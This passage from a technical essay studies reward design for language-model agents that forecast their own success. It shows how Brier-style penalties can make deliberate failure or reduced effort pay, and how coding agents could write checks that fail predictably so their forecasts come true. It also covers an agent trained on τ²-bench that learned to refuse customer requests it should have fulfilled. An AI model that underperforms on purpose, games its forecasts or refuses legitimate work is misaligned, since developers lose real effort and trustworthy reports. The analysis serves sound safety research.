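| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

At any single threshold t, the two scalings give a model the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues present two equivalent forms, one with the error penalty and one that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from the second form's scores and dividing by 1 − t produces the first. The division doesn't change the incentives while t is fixed, but in an average over thresholds it gives high thresholds much more influence. The error-penalty form averages to the Brier score only if the thresholds have weight 2(1 − t), which favours the low ones.

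The hybrid's reward for failure has no lower limit, so an agent that forecasts nearly 1 and then fails can receive an arbitrarily large penalty. A safe rule therefore needn't be bounded, although Damani and colleagues described their result as one for bounded rules. Only the penalty for succeeding after a low forecast has to stay limited, because a severe penalty for failing after a high forecast doesn't weaken the incentive to succeed.

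Wu and colleagues present their averaging as a way to avoid tuning the balance between accuracy and calibration by hand. It automatically sets the weight to the largest safe value, because at q = 0 the model abstains at essentially every threshold, so success and failure earn the same and D(0) = 0. For example, their second rule weights thresholds in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε, which emphasizes both extremes. This produces the clipped logarithmic reward with a weight of exactly 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

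A developer who wants a margin can add a fixed bonus for success. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward with the three weak properties is a weighted average of this kind plus constants, where the constant for success is at least as large as the one for failure. For example, *The Confidence Dichotomy* uses a reward with a Brier penalty and w = 1/3. This reward equals one third of the Brier average plus a bonus of 2/3 for success.

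### Stating the threshold during training

Before they tried averaging, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a random threshold stated in each prompt, and rewarded it using the error-penalty scoring. In theory this gives the right incentive at every threshold, but the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold. It refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this to a noisy training signal.

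The size of the penalties probably contributed. At t = 0.99, an error loses 99 points, while a correct answer never gains more than 1. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always answers, whatever the threshold, has an infinite average loss, however rarely it errs. Early in training, before a model has learned to use the stated threshold, refusing everything is an easy way to avoid that loss. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a later method, RLEC, that does teach models to adapt their refusals to the target in the prompt, so the difficulty isn't inherent in stated thresholds.

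Sometimes a developer wants a model to give up when it is unlikely to succeed, for example where a wrong answer would spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues propose choosing a probability c, then subtracting the constant f(c) from every success reward and g(c) from every failure reward. They describe c as the level below which abstaining is better, but the real level is higher if the grader treats an abstention as a failure. With the Brier rule at w = 1, an honest attempt then has an expected reward of (p − c)², while failing with a forecast of 0 earns c², so failing gives the higher reward whenever p is below 2c. A developer who chose c = 0.2 would get refusals on tasks that the model could do up to 40% of the time, and would need c = 0.1 to set the threshold at 20%.

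### Penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence

All strictly proper rules have the same best forecast, but they differ in what they charge for missing it. The loss from forecasting q when the truth is p is the sensitivity added up between the two, with each point weighted by its distance from p:

loss = ∫ (x − p)·s(x) dx, from x = p to x = q

If the sensitivity rises with the forecast, overstating p lowers the average reward more than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias, and they call the reverse an overconfidence bias. Their third theorem shows that a strictly decreasing second derivative of the average reward with respect to the forecast is sufficient for an underconfidence bias, and a strictly increasing one is sufficient for an overconfidence bias.

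The Brier rule has constant sensitivity and a loss of w(q − p)² when the forecast is q and the true probability is p, so it has neither bias. The hybrid's sensitivity is 1/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. If the true probability is 0.7, the hybrid's loss is 0.130 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.047 for a forecast of 0.5. The Brier loss at w = 1 is 0.04 for both.

Tan and colleagues built two families of safe rules, each with an adjustable parameter. Both families approach Brier at w = 1 as the parameter shrinks to zero. As it grows, the Overconfidence rules move towards the plain success reward, and the Underconfidence rules move towards the hybrid.

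They suggest that a model unsure of its own chances will lean towards the error with the smaller penalty, but an ideal forecaster would not. For any given forecast, the expected reward is linear in p, so an agent that is unsure of p does best by forecasting its average estimate under every strictly proper rule. Leaning makes sense only when the stated forecasts scatter around a central value, or when training stops before the model has learned its true probabilities. Real models have both problems, so experiments are needed to find out whether the bias appears.

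The experiments measured it as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence. The numbers after the names are the parameter values.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | −0.32 | −0.57 | −0.33 | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
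| Overconfidence-1000 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Brier, w = 1 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Hybrid | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

The top two rows are usually far more overconfident than the rest, as the theory predicts. The order of the other four is unreliable. With Qwen 3, the hybrid left the model more overconfident than Brier did, and with Qwen 2.5 on modified HotpotQA, Overconfidence-4 gave the best-balanced result. A seventh experiment, Qwen 3 on DeepMath, showed no clear order at all, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the many badly formatted answers in that run.

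Even the result for Overconfidence-1000 has a simpler explanation than asymmetry: the rule's penalties are too small to give the model much incentive to correct its initial overconfidence in either direction. When the true probability is 0.7, the penalty is 0.004 for forecasting 0.9, a tenth of the Brier penalty, and 0.006 for forecasting 0.5.

Calibration also differs widely between easy and hard tasks, which the averages don't show. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 trained with Brier was overconfident by only 0.02 overall, but it understated its chances by 0.09 on the easiest third of problems and overstated them by 0.19 on the hardest third. Even a calibrated model would show some of this pattern if it couldn't tell exactly how hard each problem was. The hybrid reduced the overstatement on hard problems only slightly, to 0.17, while Underconfidence-4 reduced it to 0.11.

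The hybrid penalizes confident errors more heavily, but it also gives agents less incentive to succeed at hard tasks. For small p, an honest attempt is worth about p²/2 under the hybrid, half of its p² under Brier. At p = 0.1, that is only about 0.005 more than failing on purpose, so even a slight penalty for effort would make failing the better choice.

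## What changes when the agent forecasts before or during the work?

A model can answer a question first and then state how likely the answer is to be right. That forecast can't affect the answer, which is already finished. But a developer deciding whether a long job is worth running needs the forecast before the agent starts or while it is working. The agent then works with a forecast already on record, and that forecast changes how much it gains by succeeding.

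### Failing to match an earlier forecast

Once an agent has forecast q, the Brier penalty makes success worth D(q) = 1 − w + 2wq more than failure. At w = 2 this is 4q − 1, which is negative for any forecast below 0.25. For example, an agent that has forecast 0.2 gets −0.28 if it succeeds and −0.08 if it fails, so it does better by failing.

The failure threshold at w = 2, however, is 0.5. The two numbers differ because an agent that can still choose its forecast can forecast 0, fail, and lose nothing. Once it has forecast q, it loses 2q² by failing, so failure is less attractive. The table gives the average reward at w = 2 for an agent whose best effort succeeds with probability p.

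| p | Forecast p, then try | Forecast p, then fail | Forecast 0, then fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.72 | 0 |

At p = 0.4, an agent that has honestly forecast 0.4 should try the task, but it would have earned more by forecasting 0 and failing on purpose. At p = 0.2, even an agent that has forecast honestly gains by then abandoning the task.

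The cut-off (p = 0.25) is half the threshold (p = 0.5) because D(p) is the slope of the honest value V(p). V(p) falls until the cut-off and returns to 0 at the threshold.

Asking for the forecast first therefore doesn't prevent planned failure, because the agent still chooses the forecast. Once it has forecast 0, success would lower its reward by a full point, so it has an incentive to fail as planned. A weight below 1 removes that incentive, because D(q) is then positive after every forecast.

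### When effort has a cost

So far, we have assumed that effort doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. In practice, a developer may penalize long outputs or extra tool calls, and careful work needs more of both. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) adapts a model from the economics of employment: the agent chooses how much effort to make, the developer can't observe that choice, and more effort subtracts more from the agent's payoff but raises the chance of success. The agents in this model earn a bonus for success and nothing for forecasts, but a forecast reward is easy to add.

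Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 if it makes little effort and 0.8 if it makes a lot, and the extra effort reduces its reward by 0.3. If the developer rewarded success alone, the extra effort would add 0.6 to the average reward, twice that reduction. If the developer also applies a Brier penalty with w = 1 and asks for the forecast q first, the extra effort adds 0.6 × D(q) instead, where D(q) = 2q at this weight.

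- After a forecast of 0.2, effort adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is less than the cost, so the agent makes little effort and succeeds 20% of the time.
- After a forecast of 0.8, effort adds 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. The agent works hard and succeeds 80% of the time.

Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, and the agent earns 0.64 − 0.3 = 0.34 with the high forecast but only 0.04 with the low one. An agent that considered both would choose the high forecast. But an agent that starts with the low forecast has no reason to work harder afterwards, so it does less work than it could, without failing on purpose. The developer cannot detect this from the agent's record, because the agent forecasts 20% and succeeds 20% of the time, which is perfect calibration.

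To rule this out, the developer needs effort to pay after every possible forecast:

(gain in p) × D(q) > cost, for all q

D(q) is smallest at q = 0, where it equals 1 − w. The condition becomes

w < 1 − cost / (gain in p)

In the example, the limit on w is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. At w = 0.4, effort adds 0.36 to the expected reward even after a forecast of 0, which is more than its cost of 0.3. If the cost is as large as the gain in p, no positive weight is below the limit, but effort wouldn't increase the agent's net reward under a success-only reward either.

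The developer could set a weaker limit on w if the agent makes only honest forecasts. The lowest forecast it will then give is 0.2, after which effort is still worthwhile for any w below about 0.83. This weaker limit is risky for a model that hasn't yet learned to forecast well, because a forecast of 0.05 could still discourage effort. An agent that planned its forecast and effort together would work hard at much higher weights, up to 3.125, where forecasting 0 and failing becomes the better plan.

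For other scoring rules, the condition is D(0) > cost / (gain in p). With the logarithmic rule clipped at 0.01 and 0.99, D is lowest at the smallest permitted forecast, and the limit in this example halves from 0.218 to 0.109. The Brier-log hybrid has D(0) = 0, so an agent that has forecast 0 does not gain from costly effort unless the developer adds a bonus for success. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 0.5.

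Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result. In their setting, a forecaster predicts what will follow from an action, and its forecasts determine which action a decision-maker takes. They add an accuracy score between 0 and 1 to the payoff from the action. The best action stays optimal if the weight on that score is smaller than the smallest difference in expected payoff between any two actions. In the effort example, that difference is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so their rule would allow weights below 0.3. The bound of 0.5 is the same difference divided by the gain in p. Their bound is stricter because it must hold for every bounded proper score and every kind of payoff.

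Even a weight that meets the bound changes how the agent distributes its effort. D(q) equals 1 + w(2q − 1), so success is worth more than 1 after a forecast above one half and less than 1 after a forecast below it. At w = 0.4, success is worth 1.32 to an agent that has forecast 0.9, and 0.68 to one that has forecast 0.1. If the agent can choose any level of effort, as in Su's model, it will work harder than it would under a success-only reward on tasks it expects to complete, and less hard on tasks it expects to fail, though a developer might well want the opposite.

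### Many forecasts in one task

Agents often take dozens of steps, and a developer may ask for a new forecast at each one. The simplest reward scores all T forecasts against the final outcome and subtracts every penalty:

reward = a − w[(q₁ − a)² + … + (q_T − a)²]

If the forecast stays at q throughout, the bracket is T(q − a)². The reward is then the same as for a single forecast with weight wT, so the largest safe weight falls to 1/T, or about 0.033 for a 30-step task. If w stayed at 1, the effective weight would be 30 and the failure threshold about 0.967, so the agent would gain by deliberately failing tasks that it could complete 96% of the time.

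The same limit applies when the forecasts vary. Success is worth 1 − w Σ(1 − 2q_t), which is lowest, at 1 − wT, when every forecast is 0. Dividing the total penalty by T restores the limit of 1 on w. Any other set of weights on the steps also works if it adds up to no more than 1, so a developer can put more weight on the early forecasts if those matter most.

An agent that learns as it works loses less reward to forecast penalties than these worst cases suggest. In a ten-step task with p = 0.6 and summed penalties at w = 0.25, an agent that learns nothing along the way forecasts 0.6 ten times, and its average reward is 0.6 − 0.25 × 2.4 = 0. If a test after the fifth step shows for certain whether it will succeed, its last five forecasts are perfect and its average reward is 0.3. Repeated scoring therefore has the benefit of giving the agent a reason to test its work early. This doesn't raise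 the safe limit, because some tasks give no such information until the end.

Scoring a forecast at every step can also reward an agent for taking longer. A developer may score each forecast as 1 − (q − a)² instead of −(q − a)². The extra 1 changes nothing when there is only one forecast, but when scores are summed, each additional step earns up to one more point. An agent that forecasts 0 for fifty steps and then fails gets 50 points, while one that succeeds in ten steps with perfect forecasts gets 11, ten for the forecasts and one for the task. Averaging the scores removes this incentive but leaves a smaller one, because an agent that already knows the outcome can take idle steps with accurate forecasts to dilute its earlier mistakes. Scoring a fixed number of forecasts would avoid both problems.

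Halfway through a task, some forecasts are on record and others are still open. Suppose the penalties are averaged, a share s of the forecasts is already fixed at q, and the agent now has a chance p of succeeding, which won't change before the end. If it continues honestly, it earns more than it would by giving up and forecasting 0 from then on. The difference is

p × [1 − w + w(1 − s)p + 2wsq]

and giving up is better when the bracket is negative. With s = 0, this gives the usual failure threshold. With s = 1, the bracket is D(q). At w = 2, an agent that is halfway through and has learned nothing new gives up if p is below 1/3, which lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

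An agent can also gain by giving up when its chances improve partway through the task. Suppose it forecast 0.1 for the first half and then finds an approach with a 70% chance of working. At w = 2, its average reward is −0.08 if it continues and −0.01 if it gives up. If penalties are averaged and w is at most 1, the bracket can't be negative, so the agent can't gain by giving up at any stage.

### Step forecasts scored against the final outcome

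Three studies from October 2026 trained agents to forecast while they worked. Of these, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used the reward closest to the one above. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step the agent writes an action and then its confidence that the whole episode will succeed, so it forecasts after choosing the action but before seeing the result.

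Training was group-relative, with six attempts at each task. A step's credit has two parts, each measured against the group's average: the outcome of the episode, and a score for that step's own forecast. In the notation used here, and leaving out constants and a small reward for correct formatting, one of the four versions gives each step

a − (q − a)² + 0.4q(1 − q)

A step gets no credit for the forecasts at other steps, so the penalties don't accumulate over the episode. In effect, each step has w = 1, the largest safe weight for a single forecast.

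The last term is meant to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. It also makes the reward slightly improper, because the best forecast is (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 0.14 when success is impossible and 0.86 when it is certain. As a side effect, the term protects the incentive to succeed. It doesn't depend on the outcome, so D(q) is still 2q, but an agent that gives the best forecast never goes below 0.14, so it always earns at least 0.29 more by succeeding. Two of the other versions replaced this term with a reward for forecasts that differ from the group's average ("dispersion" in the table). Two versions also reweighted successes and failures so that both counted equally ("balanced").

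| Training on ALFWorld | Episodes solved | Average confidence | Calibration error | Early ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.689 |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.708 |
| Brier | 19.4% | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier | 19.7% | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.765 |
| Brier with dispersion | 18.9% | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier with dispersion | 20.3% | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.737 |

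The confidence and calibration columns cover all steps, while the ranking score covers only the first three steps of each episode. The ranking score is the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher forecast than a step from a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Much of the large fall in calibration error came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Failed episodes run longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes. Forecasting 0.057 at every step would give a Brier score of about 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The ranking scores are better evidence of useful forecasts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success after training, compared with 49% before.

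Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the early ranking score didn't clearly improve in that comparison. The agent had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A developer would want an honest agent to recognize hard tasks in this way, but an agent that had learned to give up on them would produce the same pattern.

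The agent probably didn't give up on a large scale, since its success rate stayed within about a percentage point of the untrained agent's under all four forecast rewards. But the control agent, rewarded only for success, didn't improve either. The agent was hardly learning to do the tasks in any of these runs, so they can't show whether a forecast reward slows that learning. A run on TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games, is more informative because success rose from 14.6% to 26.2% with the Brier version of the reward. Hathidara didn't test for deliberate failure in either environment, for example by looking for tasks that only the control still solved.

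Some of the training used recorded episodes instead of live ones. At each point in an old episode, the agent proposed an action and a forecast, and the forecast was scored against the recorded outcome. The agent can't improve its forecast score by failing, because nothing it writes changes that outcome. The ranking score over all steps rose from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld. On ALFWorld, however, a simple formula based on the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, better than the trained forecasts. Recorded episodes also become less representative of the agent's behaviour as that behaviour changes.

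### A bonus for predicting that a check will fail

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained coding agents to forecast the result of each action before taking it. The agent predicts whether a check, such as a test or a script that reproduces a bug, will pass or fail, and whether the command will exit cleanly. It then marks the forecast as one it trusts or abstains from committing to it. When the check gives a clear result, the reward is:

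| Decision and result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted, correct, clean exit | +0.05 |
| Trusted, correct, but the command crashed | 0 |
| Trusted, wrong | −0.0625 |
| Abstained | −0.02 |

With these amounts, trusting a clean-exit forecast earns a higher average reward than abstaining when the forecast is more than about 38% likely to be right. The average reward is positive when that probability is above about 56%.

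A correct forecast that a check will fail earns the same bonus as a correct forecast that it will pass. This is reasonable because a script that reproduces a bug should fail before the bug is fixed, and an agent that predicts this has understood the problem. But once the agent has trusted a forecast of failure, it earns 0.1125 more if the check fails than if it passes. The agent also chooses which checks to run and often writes the scripts itself, so it can arrange a failure and be sure of predicting it correctly.

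Ge and colleagues guarded against some self-fulfilling forecasts. The agent earns nothing for correctly predicting a crash. It also earns no bonus for predicting that a check will give no clear result, because it could cause that at will by disguising the test command. But their rules don't exclude a script that always reports failure, which the agent could likewise use to make its own forecast come true.

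A single bonus is small next to the reward of 1 for solving the task, but the bonuses are summed over an attempt of up to 50 steps, and twenty of them would equal that reward. The training method then rescales the bonuses by comparing each step's future bonuses with those of other steps that made the same forecast. It adds the result, an adjustment of up to 2 in either direction, to the credit for solving the task, which lies between −1 and 1 apart from a small term for format and length. The agent gains less by switching to easier forecasts, because a correct prediction of failure is compared only with other predictions of failure. It could still gain by running extra checks with obvious results, because each one adds to the totals of the steps before it.

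The model learns to forecast from a separate loss, which trains it to predict results that have already occurred. The bonus for trusted forecasts is the only part of the training that rewards an action for having a predictable result.

In a second set of experiments, on command-line tasks, the agent forecasts whether the whole task will succeed, and the training scores its last forecast. This setup is much closer to the problem of an agent that fails on purpose. With the amounts in the table, an agent that has trusted a forecast of failure gets 0.05 if it fails and 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375 if it succeeds, so it still gets far more by succeeding, at least before the rescaling.

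The results show no overall harm to the work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the 32-billion-parameter agent trained with the full method solved 57.2%. A version with forecasts but without the trust bonus and its step-by-step credit solved 54.2%, and a version trained without forecasts solved 51.0%. The three versions ranked in the same order for the smaller models. During training, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% while the number of steps per attempt held steady, which is evidence that the agent did not pad its work with easy checks.

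None of this tests whether the agent chose checks because it knew they would fail. Ge and colleagues screened 2,442 commands that touched test files for tampering and found no reward hacking, but writing a new script designed to fail predictably isn't test tampering. A more direct test would count how often the agent ran scripts that failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

### Learning only from successful episodes

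In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to forecast their own actions. The model learns to predict its current action and the next two from the history so far, but only on episodes that succeeded. This forecasting loss is added to the ordinary training for success with a weight of 0.01. Because failed episodes don't count toward the forecasting loss, the agent can't lower that loss by failing predictably.

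The restriction to successes was essential. When Yu and colleagues included failed episodes, the task reward fell to zero within the first few training steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the two objectives, since the model was learning to reproduce failures that the rest of its training discouraged.

With the restriction in place, the method raised success over the same training without forecasts, from 90.5% to 95.5% on ALFWorld and from 64.5% to 77.0% on WebShop. The one bad result was on the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where success fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

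The explanation is that refusing often counted as success. In 38% of the airline tasks, the right result is to leave the booking database unchanged, so an agent that refuses the customer's request succeeds. Early in training, the agent succeeded on 52% of these tasks but on only 8.9% of the tasks that required a change. If those rates applied across the whole set, nearly four in five successful episodes would have been refusals. The model learned to predict refusals and, because the same network chooses its actions, began to refuse requests it should have carried out. Those tasks then succeeded even less often, so refusals made up an even larger share of the successful episodes.

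This resembles giving up, but nothing in the reward made a wrong refusal worth more than an honest attempt. The model copied an easy behaviour from tasks where that behaviour was correct to tasks where it was wrong. Filtering by success therefore protects against predictable failure but not against predictable, easy success. In retail, where only 4.4% of tasks call for no change, success rose from 17.5% to 29.4%.

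The airline result is also based on few tasks. The test set had 20, each attempted four times, so the fall is eight fewer successes out of 80. Yu and colleagues base their explanation on the mix of tasks and the early success rates rather than a run without the refusal tasks. They didn't test for deliberate failure in the sense used here, and their agents never stated a probability of success that they could have made come true.

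## How has earlier theory paid forecasters who control the outcome?

Decades before language models existed, economists studied the problem of forecasters who control the outcome. A factory manager who promises a level of output also controls that output, and a programmer who estimates a finishing date can work slowly enough to finish on that date.

### A bonus for ambitious targets

Soviet planners used to pay factories a bonus for meeting or beating a target, so managers had good reason to argue that their factories could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on the choice. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, describes three stages:

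1. The planners announce a tentative target ȳ, a tentative bonus B̄ and three coefficients, α, β and γ.
2. The factory picks its own target ŷ, which changes the planned bonus to B̄ + β(ŷ − ȳ).
3. The factory produces y. It receives the planned bonus, plus α for each unit above its target or minus γ for each unit below it.

The scheme works if 0 < α < β < γ. Raising the target by one unit adds β to the planned bonus. If output exceeds the target, the factory loses α in return, so it gains by raising the target. If output falls short, it loses γ, so it gains by lowering the target. The best target for the factory is therefore its true output. Producing more also raises the bonus, whatever the target, because each extra unit is worth γ below the target and α above it, and both are positive.

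Suppose α = 2, β = 3 and γ = 4, the tentative target is 100 units, the tentative bonus is 1,000, and the factory can make 120 units.

| Target | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 1,060 |
| 100 | 120 | 1,040 |
| 140 | 120 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 700 |

The last row shows the equivalent of deliberate failure. The factory promises to make nothing and makes nothing, so it hits its target exactly but earns 360 less than it could.

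The formula can be rearranged into a combined reward: a constant, plus β for each unit of output, minus a penalty for any gap between output and the target. The penalty is β − α per unit of overshoot and γ − β per unit of shortfall. In the example both are 1, a third of the payment per unit of output, so the scheme resembles a task reward with an absolute-gap penalty and w = 1/3. Requiring α to be positive keeps the overshoot penalty below the payment for output, which corresponds to w < 1. The shortfall penalty needs no upper limit because it only makes output more valuable. Soviet standards set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it, so each unit of overshoot or shortfall carried a penalty of at least 30% of the payment for a unit of output.

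When output is uncertain, the factory picks the target it will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α), or one half in the example. Such a target is useful when output can take many values. On a pass-or-fail task, as with the absolute-gap penalty, the forecast would show only whether p was above or below that ratio.

Effort makes the promise more reliable. If extra effort costs the manager the equivalent of 3.5 per unit, making up a shortfall is worthwhile because each missing unit would cost 4. Exceeding the target is not, because each extra unit earns only 2. The manager therefore chooses a target that ordinary effort would reach only a third of the time, and works harder whenever ordinary effort would fall short.

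The main objection is that planners tend to base new targets on past results, so a factory that does well gets a harder target in later years. Suppose they raise the tentative target by half of any extra output and leave the tentative bonus at 1,000. One more unit this year then earns 3 now, but loses 1.5 in every later year that the higher target stays in force. After three years, the manager would have been better off holding back. Weitzman acknowledged this problem but left it out of his equations. He thought the reform made it less acute, because planners were supposed to set their numbers once for a whole five-year plan. Snowberger (1977), in a comment on *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse the problem with two periods. Weitzman also reserved judgement on how the scheme would work in practice, and mentioned reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it.

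### Payments that leave no profit in sabotage

A firm can also ask many people for forecasts, for example by letting employees bet on whether a product will be released. An employee who has bet against the release can then profit by sabotaging it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to act against the principal, the person or firm that pays for the forecasts. They characterize all proper scoring rules with this property.

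The constraint is easy to derive for an agent that can shift the probabilities of the outcomes at will after reporting. If two outcomes are worth the same to the principal, they must pay the agent the same, or the agent would accept slightly worse results overall to get more of the better-paid outcome. The same goes for gambles. An even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 1 has the same expected value to the principal as a certain 0.5, so it must also pay the same on average. Only one form of payment satisfies these demands:

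payment = s(r)·u + b(r), with s(r) ≥ 0

Here r is the agent's report, u is the outcome's value to the principal, and the report determines the numbers s(r) and b(r). When success is worth 1 and failure 0, s(r) equals D(q), the value of success after a forecast. The constraint is then D(q) ≥ 0, as in the general test for safe rules.

The constraint is stricter when outcomes are graded, because the reward must be linear in the grade. The squared difference between forecast and grade is not linear, so it led the coding agent to prefer a predictable patch to a better rewrite. The blended Brier penalty, which is linear in the grade, removed that preference.

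In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar result for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Their principal always follows the recommendation, so the expert controls the choice almost as fully as an agent that acts. They show that if the principal pays by the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score, the expert can gain by recommending a bad action. If the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, an honest prediction scores 0.25 on average. If another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, an honest prediction scores 1, so the expert recommends that action instead.

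They prove that every proper payment in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Such a payment can strictly reward honesty about the project's expected value, but not about other features of the outcome, such as its variance. This limit does not matter for a pass-or-fail task, because the expected value is the success probability.

The Brier reward at w = 1 fits this description. Forecasting q is equivalent to buying 2q shares, each worth 1 if the task succeeds, for a total price of q². The price of an additional share rises from 0 to 1 as q does, and the agent stops buying when the price reaches its true p. At w = 2, an agent that forecasts 0 holds minus one share, which is a short position on success. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result rules out such positions.

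Preventing sabotage is expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove, roughly, that a principal-aligned mechanism for n agents must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that permits bad incentives. A simple market shows why. Suppose each trader in turn changes a shared forecast and receives the resulting improvement in the Brier score. The payments largely cancel, so if the forecast starts at 0.5, the total never exceeds 0.25, however many people trade. But a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.4 loses 0.32 if the project succeeds and gains 0.48 if it fails. The principal could remove the temptation with a bonus of 0.8 for success. Every trader who might lower the forecast needs a similar bonus, so the total can grow with the number of traders.

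A principal could avoid sabotage by paying nothing, so the costs of different mechanisms should be compared only when they reward information equally strongly. In a 2009 erratum, Shi and colleagues say that a rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed dummy report, there is some true distribution for which honesty pays at least c more than that report. For a Brier penalty with weight w, the dummy report with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.5, which gives c = w/4. The largest safe weight therefore provides an incentive of at most a quarter of the payment for success.

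Developers can give out reward points for free, so giving more than necessary hardly matters when training a single agent. But if a team of agents shares one outcome, each forecaster needs its own reward for success.

### A worker who predicts a finishing time

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a case closer to the self-forecasting agent. A worker and a manager each have private information about how long a task will take. The worker sends the manager a message, the manager predicts a completion time t̂, and the worker then finishes at time t. The worker can't finish faster than best effort allows, but can work slowly or pretend that a finished task is unfinished.

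Some natural payment rules fail. Suppose the manager predicts that the worker will finish at time t̂, and the worker finishes at time t. The worker's score is 2t̂ − t, and the manager's is a constant minus (t̂ − t)². Once the prediction is made, the worker gains by finishing quickly, but a later predicted time also raises the worker's score, so the worker has a reason to mislead the manager. They can do better still by agreeing on a late date and having the worker finish exactly then.

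Bacon and colleagues want the manager to predict truthfully, the worker to share information and work at best effort, and the pair to have nothing to gain from collusion. They prove that the following conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- The manager's score and the worker's score are each highest on average when the prediction equals the expected completion time.
- The worker's score never rises when the task takes longer.
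- The sum of the two scores never rises when the task takes longer.

The worker's score must reward accuracy too, or the worker would gain by steering the prediction. Every score that meets the accuracy condition has the form

score = f(t) + G(t̂) + (t − t̂)·G′(t̂)

where G is a convex function. The worker's score never rises with time if f′(t) + G′(t̂) ≤ 0 for every possible t and t̂, and the corresponding sum for both scores must also be at most zero.

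One member of this family deducts c(t̂ − t)² for predicting t̂ hours when the job takes t, and k for every hour it takes. To meet the effort condition, k must be at least 2c times the longest permitted time. With a limit of 40 hours and c = 0.01, that means k ≥ 0.8. Suppose the prediction was 30 hours and the worker could finish in 20. At k = 0.05, finishing promptly scores −2 and waiting until hour 30 scores −1.5, so the worker waits. At k = 0.8, the scores are −17 and −24, so the worker finishes promptly.

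A self-forecasting agent is both worker and manager, so collusion is automatic and the relevant condition is the one on the summed score. If an agent forecasts q and earns x − w(q − x)² for a grade x between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives w ≤ 1/2, half the limit for pass-or-fail tasks. At w = 1, an agent that has forecast a grade of 0 loses reward by improving its work from 0.6 to 0.8.

Bacon's worker can only make a given result worse, so the guarantee doesn't cover a choice of method, such as the coding agent's choice between the patch and the rewrite. Using a straight line for f removes this limitation, because the average score then depends only on the average completion time.

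Bacon and colleagues also assume that the worker doesn't mind effort, or that the employer's pay already makes effort worthwhile. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He point out that earlier work on markets likewise assumed that, rewards aside, traders have no preference between working hard and loafing. Di and colleagues instead study traders who do have a preference.

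### Experts with a stake in the decision

Sometimes the forecaster can't affect the event but cares what the principal does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback from the owner of the banquet hall.

Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster by the Brier penalty and moves indoors if the forecast is 0.5 or more, which earns the forecaster a kickback worth 0.2. If the true chance of rain is 0.4, an honest forecast earns −0.24 on average. A forecast of 0.5 earns −0.25 plus the kickback, or −0.05, so the forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain.

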